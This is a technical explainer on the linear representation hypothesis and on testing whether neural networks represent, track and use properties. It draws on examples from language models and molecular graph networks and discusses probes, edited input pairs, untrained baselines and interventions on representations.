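Steering with a fixed vector assumes that a property has the same direction in every context. This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines this idea using counterfactual pairs, which differ in only one concept.

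In their setting, a language model computes a vector λ(x) for the context x and has a fixed vector γ(y) for each word y it could produce next. The probability of each word is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). A concept such as male-to-female has a linear representation among the output words if one vector d satisfies

γ(y₁) − γ(y₀) = αd, with α > 0

for every pair of words y₀ and y₁ that differ only in that concept. The vectors for "queen" − "king" and "woman" − "man" must be parallel, but α can vary from pair to pair, so their lengths may differ. In terms of paired probing, the mean pairwise cosine must be exactly 1.

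Park and colleagues define linear representation in contexts in a similar way, using pairs such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". The two contexts must differ in how likely a female word is to follow, but not in the probabilities of any concept that can vary independently of gender. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also requires the difference between the two contexts' representations to keep the same direction whatever values the other concepts take. Under these definitions, context can change the length of the difference but not its direction.

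Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, including plurals, verb forms and translations between languages. For each word pair, they calculated the average direction from the concept's other pairs and measured how far the pair's own difference extended along it. They left the pair out of the average so that it wouldn't inflate its own agreement. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the real pairs aligned with the average much better than random word pairs did. This is good evidence of shared directions, but aligning better than random pairs is a much weaker result than being exactly parallel.

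The test also reveals little about context, because each output word has the same vector wherever it appears. In another experiment, the researchers added a male-to-female direction to the representations of contexts such as "Long live the". This raised the odds of "queen" over "king" and left the odds of "King" over "king" about the same. But the addition came at the last layer, where the effect on the odds follows from the formula for the probabilities. If u is the added vector,

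change in log[P(queen)/P(king)] = u·[γ(queen) − γ(king)]

The context does not appear on the right-hand side, so the vector could not have pushed some contexts towards "queen" and others towards "king". Tan and Braun added their vectors at middle layers. The later layers process the sum of the vector and the context nonlinearly, so the same vector can have opposite effects on different questions.

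Even the cosines in the last layer depend on a choice of coordinates. Multiplying every γ(y) by an invertible matrix A and every λ(x) by the transpose of A's inverse changes the angles between vectors but leaves every probability the same. Park and colleagues therefore measure angles with an inner product that makes independent concepts perpendicular. They estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors:

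⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that later work weakened the evidence for this inner product, because even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of linear representation hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

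### Concepts without a single direction

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses has a direction, from a weak one, in which some do. The strong version conflicts with several findings in their survey. For example, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and some models represent the numbers they add on a spiral.

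The average difference can be zero even when the representation encodes the edited property perfectly. Suppose the representation places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, and an edit changes the day in each sentence to the next one. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday have the same length, but their directions differ by about 51 degrees, so their cosine is 0.62. All seven steps together lead back to the starting point, so their average is zero and their mean pairwise cosine is −0.17. A property with only two values, such as the presence of a nitro group, cannot form a circle like this, but the direction of its effect can still vary with the context.

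Low agreement between difference vectors is not always evidence against a single direction for a concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that one pair of words can correspond to several concepts. For instance, "king" and "queen" differ in gender but also name different chess pieces. Even if each concept had its own fixed direction, difference vectors that mixed concepts in different proportions would still point in different directions.

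No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it only makes a claim about "some" features. Lee and colleagues recommend that any claim specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data. For example, paired edits can test the claim that "removing a nitro group moves this network's third-layer representation in one direction across these 5,000 molecules." A result for one layer or one set of molecules may not hold for another. Park and colleagues' theory covers only the last layer, for instance, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear representations in the middle of a network.

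### Removing two groups separately and together

Scattered difference vectors show that context matters, but not which part of the context. A factorial edit tests one candidate at a time by removing two features separately and then together. 4-Nitrophenol, which has both a nitro group and a hydroxyl group, gives four molecules:

| | With nitro | Without nitro |
|---|---|---|
| With hydroxyl | 4-nitrophenol, z₁₁ | phenol, z₀₁ |
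| Without hydroxyl | nitrobenzene, z₁₀ | benzene, z₀₀ |

The interaction is the nitro group's effect when the hydroxyl is present minus its effect when the hydroxyl is absent:

I = (z₁₁ − z₀₁) − (z₁₀ − z₀₀)

If the two effects add, the interaction I is zero. Now suppose that removing the nitro group gives (3, 1) with the hydroxyl present and (2, 0) without it. The interaction is then (1, 1), nearly half as long as the first effect, so averaging the two effects would describe neither well. Rearranging the terms shows that I also measures how much the nitro group changes the hydroxyl's effect. One chemical reason to expect such a change is that the nitro group lowers the hydroxyl's pKa from about 10 to about 7, making it several hundred times more acidic.

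Mean pooling can create an interaction that has nothing to do with chemistry. The nitro group makes up three of the ten heavy atoms in 4-nitrophenol and three of the nine in nitrobenzene, so its effect on the mean differs even if every atom's vector stays fixed. Multiplying each of the four representations by its molecule's number of heavy atoms (10, 7, 9 and 6) makes the interaction exactly zero when the atom vectors are fixed. Any interaction that remains comes from atoms whose vectors depend on both groups. In a message-passing network without a virtual node, no atom vector in 4-nitrophenol can depend on both groups after one layer, so an interaction after that layer would indicate a mistake in the calculation.

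The same design can test how a hydroxyl's effect depends on the ring it is attached to. Phenol and cyclohexanol each have a hydroxyl group on a ring of six carbons, but only phenol's ring is aromatic. Removing the hydroxyl turns phenol into benzene and cyclohexanol into cyclohexane. Both edits reduce the number of heavy atoms from seven to six, so a difference in size cannot explain why the hydroxyl's effect would differ between the two rings.

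For sentences, a researcher could vary gender and number together, using *el programador*, *la programadora*, *los programadores* and *las programadoras*. The two properties are likely to interact, because the Spanish masculine plural can refer to a mixed group. Changing *los programadores* to *las programadoras* may turn a group of men and women into a group of women, while the singular edit turns one man into one woman.

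Two effects that add up in one layer can interact in the next, because each layer transforms its input non-linearly. Off-target changes, such as a change in the molecule's size, can also interact. If the network responds to size non-linearly, removing any two groups will produce an interaction. A sham version of the experiment can check for this by using an isopropyl group, which is the same size, in place of the nitro group, so that the four molecules are 4-isopropylphenol, phenol, cumene and benzene. If their interaction is about as large as the original one and points the same way, the nitro group is probably not responsible for it.

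## Whether a property is present, tracked or used

A network can register the nitro group in every molecule it processes and still predict solubility from the molecule's size alone. Edited pairs show how the representation changes, but not what the later layers do with that change. Three claims therefore need separate evidence:

- **Present:** a simple model can predict the property from the representations of ordinary inputs.
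- **Tracked:** the representation changes systematically and selectively when the property changes and the rest of the input stays the same.
- **Used:** the network's output depends on that change in the representation.

Correlational probes test whether a property is present in a representation, and edited pairs test whether the representation tracks it. To test whether the model uses the property, researchers have to change the representation itself.

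A property can be present without being tracked. In the toy network z = 2R, which represents only a molecule's size, a probe could detect the group with about 79% accuracy on a balanced sample because molecules with the group tended to be larger. But replacing the group with something of equal size would not change z.

A representation can also track a property that the network doesn't use. Suppose the representation is (F, R), where F is 1 if the molecule contains the group and 0 if it doesn't, and R is the molecule's size. The network's output is y = 10R. Removing the group changes F from 1 to 0 in every molecule, but F has no effect on y.

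An edit can change the output even if the model does not use the edited property. If removing the group also lowers R from 1 to 0.7, the output falls from 10 to 7. The representation tracks the group, but the edit changes the output only through the molecule's size.

A network can use a property that the usual tests miss, so the three claims don't form a strict sequence. For example, a representation might consist of two numbers that have the same sign when a molecule has a particular chemical group and opposite signs when it does not. No straight line separates the molecules with the group from those without it. Removing the group changes (1, 1) to (1, −1) and (−1, −1) to (−1, 1), so the average change is zero when the two cases are equally common. A later layer could still detect the group by multiplying the two numbers.

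### Why a changed representation is weak evidence

A representation is a function of the input, so almost any edit will change it, even in a network with random weights. The difference vectors in such a network can also be nearly parallel, because deleting a nitro group changes the input in much the same way each time. The network does respond to nitro groups, and someone could train a later layer to use that response. But neither a nonzero difference nor high directional agreement shows that the network learned anything about nitro groups during training. A change in the output doesn't show this either, because the output is also a function of the input and will usually change a little after any edit.

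A stronger case for tracking needs a comparison with an untrained network. It also needs evidence that the edit mainly affects the property it targets, and that it has a larger effect than control edits.

### What untrained networks already encode

Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that probes detect functional groups about as well in an untrained GCN or GraphGPS as in a trained one. The table gives the average scores for all six networks on functional groups and on measures of three-dimensional shape such as asphericity.

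| Network | 3D shape (R²), untrained → trained | Functional groups (AUC), untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | no result | 0.905 → 0.925 |
| GIN | below 0 in both | 0.897 → 0.799 |
| Graphormer | −0.279 → 0.417 | 0.975 → 0.965 |
| GRPE | 0.186 → 0.610 | 0.996 → 0.995 |
| GraphGPS | 0.541 → 0.505 | 0.981 → 0.971 |
| TokenGT | 0.083 → 0.589 | 0.963 → 0.993 |

(An R² below 0 is worse than always predicting the average.)

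Four of the six networks scored slightly or clearly lower on functional groups after training. A high score for a trained GraphGPS is therefore little evidence of what it learned. For shape, training greatly improved the scores of Graphormer, GRPE and TokenGT. An untrained baseline can thus help distinguish properties that the architecture supplies from ones that training makes easier to read.

In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) found even less difference between trained and untrained versions of SynFlowNet, a network that builds drug-like molecules from purchasable ingredients and known reactions. They ran 32,054 molecules through an untrained network with the same architecture and probed for 11 properties. On every property, the untrained network came within 0.036 of the trained one or did slightly better. For drug-likeness, which the trained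 network had learned to maximise, R² was 0.581 without training and 0.586 with it.

Training changed SynFlowNet, because the untrained version could not generate good molecules. The probes did not detect the change because they tested for properties that software can calculate directly from the molecule's graph, rather than for anything about choosing the next reaction. A S and colleagues used only one set of random weights, but another set would be unlikely to turn the gap of 0.005 between the trained and untrained versions into a large one.

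If edited pairs show similar agreement in trained and untrained networks, training was not needed to produce it. A drop in agreement after training is harder to interpret, because the network may have learned to treat the hydroxyl groups of phenol and ethanol differently.

### Properties that a task does not need

Another baseline is a network trained on a task for which the property is useless. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They filtered a large dataset to keep only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on random samples of equal size from the full dataset.

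Probes predicted tense about equally well whether a network had been trained only on past-tense sentences or on ordinary ones. For a network that averaged its vectors over the words of a sentence, probe accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, where guessing would score 50%. When the researchers instead trained on sentences whose subjects were all singular, probes for whether a subject was singular or plural scored 78.8%, compared with 79.5% after ordinary training. The probes could not have succeeded by memorising the verbs or nouns, because those in the test sentences did not appear in the probes' training data.

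Much of the information came from the word vectors the models started with, which were pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same network on the full dataset from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. In artificial tasks, they found that models encoded a property to some extent when it was scattered through the data as random noise.

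This is the classic evidence that a property can be present when a task does not require it. It does not quite prove that the models' answers ignored tense, because a model trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond differently to a present-tense one. Finding out would require testing it on present-tense sentences.

### Separating composition from geometry

The training objective can also change how easily a probe can read a property, as a study of atomistic models shows. These networks take the elements and positions of a molecule's atoms as input. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) tested how much ten of them encode beyond composition, meaning the proportions of each element and the total number of atoms. Composition alone explains about 39% of the variance in the HOMO-LUMO gap among small organic molecules, so an ordinary probe can predict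 the gap fairly well without any information about structure.

Steier's method works as follows:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts each number in the representation from the molecule's composition.
2. Subtract the predictions from the representation.
3. Train a linear probe to predict the HOMO-LUMO gap from what is left.

The probe receives z − Bc, where c is the composition vector and B contains the regression weights. Steier calls the remaining information geometric, but it includes anything not linearly related to composition, such as which atoms share a bond.

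The probe's R² ranged from 0.081 to 0.533. Composition accounts for 0.39 of the variance, which leaves about 0.61 to explain, and the best network's representation accounted for most of that. The training objective mattered more than the architecture. PaiNN scored 0.533 when trained to predict the HOMO-LUMO gap and 0.310 when trained to predict energy. For MACE, the figures were 0.439 and about 0.1. Some advantage for the networks trained on the gap was to be expected, because they have to make the gap easy to read near the output.

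Steier also used 38,784 pairs of isomers, which have identical composition. A linear classifier predicted which molecule in a pair had the larger gap from the difference between their representations after the regression step. It was right 94.6% of the time for PaiNN and 66.5% for a MACE network trained on energy. Composition alone gave 52.5%, which is close to guessing. The isomers are ordinary molecules rather than edited ones, but subtracting one representation from the other removes the influence of composition in much the same way.

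A property can remain in a representation after regression even if a linear probe can no longer predict it. In the study, a linear probe could not predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, after the regression step. Boosted decision trees, which can learn nonlinear relationships, still predicted it with an R² between 0.68 and 0.95. Later layers of a network are also nonlinear, so they might still use the information that regression leaves behind.

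### Comparing edits and properties in a table

Selectivity is easiest to judge with several edits and several properties side by side. Suppose a researcher has a direction for each property, found on other molecules, and measures how far each edit moves the representation along each direction. The result might look like this, in units of the ordinary variation between molecules:

| Edit | Nitro direction | Hydroxyl direction | Size direction |
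|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nitro | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Remove hydroxyl | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Remove isopropyl | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Removing the nitro group moves the representation five times as far along the nitro direction as removing an isopropyl group, the sham edit of the same size. It also moves the representation along the size direction, but no further than the sham edit does, as expected because both edits remove three heavy atoms. Without the isopropyl row, a reader could not tell whether 3.0 was a large effect.

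A network that responded only to size would produce a different pattern. If edit i changes the size by cᵢ and the network always responds along the same direction d, then vᵢ = cᵢd. The entry for property j, whose direction is wⱼ, is

wⱼ · vᵢ = cᵢ(wⱼ · d)

The rows are then all multiples of one another. The nitro and isopropyl rows would be identical, and each value in the hydroxyl row would be a third of the corresponding value in those rows. The nitro column could still contain large numbers, because a nitro direction from ordinary molecules may partly reflect size.

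The choice of rows also matters, because only a row for another strongly polar group, such as nitrile, could show that a nitro direction really represents polarity.

A S and colleagues built a table of this kind by editing representations instead of molecules. They trained a sparse autoencoder to describe each of SynFlowNet's 256-number vectors with an average of 64 features from a list of 1,024. They set one feature to zero, rebuilt the vector and measured how much each probe's score fell. For features with substantial effects, the target property's score fell 8 to 23 times as much as the other properties' scores did on average.

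One feature reached a ratio of 44, but the score for its target fell by only 0.014, compared with an average of about 0.0003 for the rest. Ratios therefore need to appear alongside effect sizes, because otherwise a feature that does almost nothing can look like the most selective one.

### Swapping, adding and erasing

To test whether a network uses a property, researchers leave the input alone and change the representation partway through the computation. The remaining layers run as usual, and any change in the output must come from the altered numbers. If u is a direction of length 1 associated with the property, and v is the difference vector for the pair, the main options are:

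- **Swapping:** z − (u·v)u
- **Adding a difference vector:** z − v̄
- **Erasing:** z − (u·z)u

Swapping gives the original representation the edited input's value along u and leaves the rest unchanged. Adding applies the same average change v̄ to every input, with a minus sign here because v̄ points from the edited version to the original. The Spanish study's masked-word test worked this way, and steering vectors do something similar during text generation. Erasing sets the value along u to zero, so it doesn't need an edited version of the input.

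Swapping all of z is usually pointless if everything the later layers receive passes through it, because the output will be the one for the edited input. Researchers learn more by swapping only part of z. In the toy network with y = 10R, swapping only F leaves the output at 10, while swapping only R lowers it to 7, so the edit's whole effect on the output came from the molecule's size.

In a real network, finding the right part is difficult. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that included this problem. In a task about facts about cities, a model that completes "Paris is on the continent of" with "Europe" should answer "Asia" if a researcher swaps in the part of its representation that encodes Tokyo's continent.

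Swapping the full vector produced the expected answer for continents in 53% of cases with Llama 3.1, averaged over layers. One likely reason is that the swap also changes things that should have stayed the same. Distributed alignment search, which learns to rotate the representation so that a few dimensions carry the variable, raised the figure to 75%. A new method that added a nonlinear step during training reached 84%. Some variables were much harder to find, such as whether to carry the one in two-digit addition, for which distributed alignment search succeeded in 54% of cases with Llama 3.1 and 31% with Gemma 2.

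High success rates can be misleading when the search is very flexible. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods may find almost any variable, including ones the model does not contain, much as an overly powerful probe can compute a property instead of reading it from the representation.

### How reliable these interventions are

An intervention on a representation can fail by leaving some of the property behind or by changing something else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both failures in BERT. BERT had to fill in the missing verb in sentences of the form "the boy with the keys … the door", choosing between "locks" and "lock". The interventions targeted the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and should have left the number of "keys", the noun just before the verb, unchanged.

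The researchers trained separate probes to check each altered representation, using sentences in which the two properties were uncorrelated. They defined three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Completeness (C)** is how closely the check for the target property matches the intended result. After a switch from singular to plural, the probe should be certain that the subject is plural. After an erasure, it should give both answers equal probability.
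- **Selectivity (S)** is how little the check for the other property changes. (Hewitt and Liang used the same word for something else, the gap between real and random labels.)
- **Reliability** is the harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its reliability is low because it leaves the target property in place.

The results for the last layer show a clear difference between switching a property and erasing it:

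| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier for the property and removes the direction the classifier uses. AlterRep uses the same classifiers but moves the representation to the other side of their boundaries, so the large difference in completeness between the two methods comes from where each one leaves the representation. A representation switched from singular to plural has a natural counterpart in the representation of a sentence with a plural subject, such as "boys". An erased representation may be unlike anything the network normally produces, because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular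 nor plural.

The low scores for erasure are also less certain because the probes that checked the results were trained only on real representations and may have given poor answers for erased ones. Canby and colleagues raise this possibility, but they take it as a sign that the idea of erasing a property is flawed rather than their test.

No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear switches did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12, which suggests a direction that works well near the output may work poorly in earlier layers. The study covers one model, one grammatical task and two properties, so the ranking could differ for other models, tasks or properties.

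The experiment is also good evidence that BERT uses the property. Without intervention, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, but after most AlterRep interventions on the last layer it was almost always wrong. The last layer feeds directly into the prediction, so it is the easiest place to find this effect.

### Switching off features in chemistry models

The results of a test are easier to see when a chemical model can turn its representation back into a molecule. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic, 2025) used SMI-TED, which compresses a SMILES string into a vector of 768 numbers and reconstructs the string from it. The paper's sparse autoencoder described each vector with 80 active features out of 6,144.

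Single features matched functional groups better than single numbers in the original vector did, especially for rare groups. For example, nitrate groups occur in 0.1% of the 5 million molecules, and the best feature identified them with a perfect F1 score of 1, compared with 0.056 for the best single number.

The researchers then set a feature to zero and decoded the altered vector with SMI-TED. Switching off a carbonyl feature replaced the carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to oxygen) with a chain of five carbons. Switching off an amine feature replaced the amine with a methyl group. Switching off a fluorine feature had less predictable results, replacing the fluorine with methyl, hydroxyl or another halogen. In these examples, the core of the molecule was preserved.

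Since the input was unchanged, the new molecules show that SMI-TED's decoder uses these features to write the corresponding groups. Cohen and colleagues give only a few examples, so it is unclear how often this works. The decoder is also meant to reconstruct the input, and a separate network that predicted toxicity from the same 768 numbers might not use the carbonyl feature.

These replacements show that erasing a feature is not a minimal edit. Exchanging a carbonyl group for a five-carbon chain also changes the molecule's size and polarity. The decoder has to put something in place of the erased feature, and the researcher does not choose the replacement.

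In the SynFlowNet study, by contrast, A S and colleagues measured selectivity for many features and properties, but they no longer had the trained network, so they could not test whether switching off a feature would change the molecules the network built. Most of the features also did not reappear when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its best match in another run was 0.237, compared with 0.214 for random features. About 3% of features had a match above 0.5, and those are safer to use in further work.

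### Encoding a concept without expressing it

A language model can represent a property of its input that does not show in its next word. For example, if a harassment report quotes a toxic message and continues with "The platform", a suitable next word might be "removed", which is not itself toxic. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied whether the features that let a probe detect toxicity in such cases also determine the next word.

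They trained linear probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. For each prompt, they traced which sparse features contributed to the probe's score and which contributed to the model's most likely next token. They then removed features that belonged to only one of the two sets. The table shows the results for two of the concepts in Gemma 2 2B:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
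|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Linked only to the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Linked only to the token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Linked to both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the features linked only to the probe cut the toxicity score by more than half without changing the next token in any prompt. Across all four concepts, removing the features linked only to the next token changed that token in 92% to 100% of cases and barely changed the concept scores. Palit and colleagues conclude that encoding a concept and producing output rely on separable circuits.

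Some of this separation is expected, because the researchers selected features that their tracing had linked to only one target. If the tracing was accurate, those features should have little effect on the other target. The notable result is that so much of the toxicity score depended on features with no apparent role in predicting the next token. The two circuits also overlap, since the features linked to both targets affected both.

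The evidence was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe's own features changed a quarter of the next tokens in Gemma, and it had almost no effect on the truthfulness score in Llama 3.2 1B. Examining only one token is also a limitation, because a model might output "removed" with or without its representation of toxicity, while its output two sentences later might still depend on that representation.

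A researcher who finds a toxicity direction with edited pairs should specify which output they think toxicity affects. The representation can track toxicity very well even if the next word does not depend on it.

### Using both kinds of edit

When a researcher edits the input, the network computes both z and z' from actual sentences or molecules. But the edit can affect the output by many routes, and comparing z and z' does not show which of them mattered. Editing the representation directly isolates one route, but the altered vector may not match any possible input, and the result depends on how the researcher found the direction to edit along.

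A researcher can run both kinds of edit on the same pairs. They first estimate the direction u from one set of pairs. On a new set, they then record whether the input edit changes the output and whether swapping only the value along u also changes it.

| | Swapping along u changes the output | Swapping along u does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Input edit changes the output** | The network probably uses the property through this direction | The output changed by another route, such as size |
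| **Input edit does not** | Other effects of the edit may cancel this one, or the altered vector may be abnormal | No sign of use for this output |

Cancellation between F and R is easy to overlook. Suppose the output is y = 3F − 10R, and removing the group again lowers F from 1 to 0 and R from 1 to 0.7. The output is −7 both before and after the edit, so the network appears not to use the group. Swapping only F changes the output to −10, which shows that the group contributes 3 through F.

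A failed swap does not prove that a property is unused. The network may store the same information in two places, so changing one copy has no effect. An input edit changes both copies, and the researcher can then look for the second copy by swapping other directions, positions or layers.

The edited input can also be used to check an intervention on the representation. If an intervention along u is meant to imitate removing a nitro group, it should move z closer to z', and the network's output should then be close to its output for the edited molecule. Erasure alone doesn't provide this comparison. The remaining gap shows how much of the edit's effect the direction missed, although some of it may come from the atoms removed with the group.
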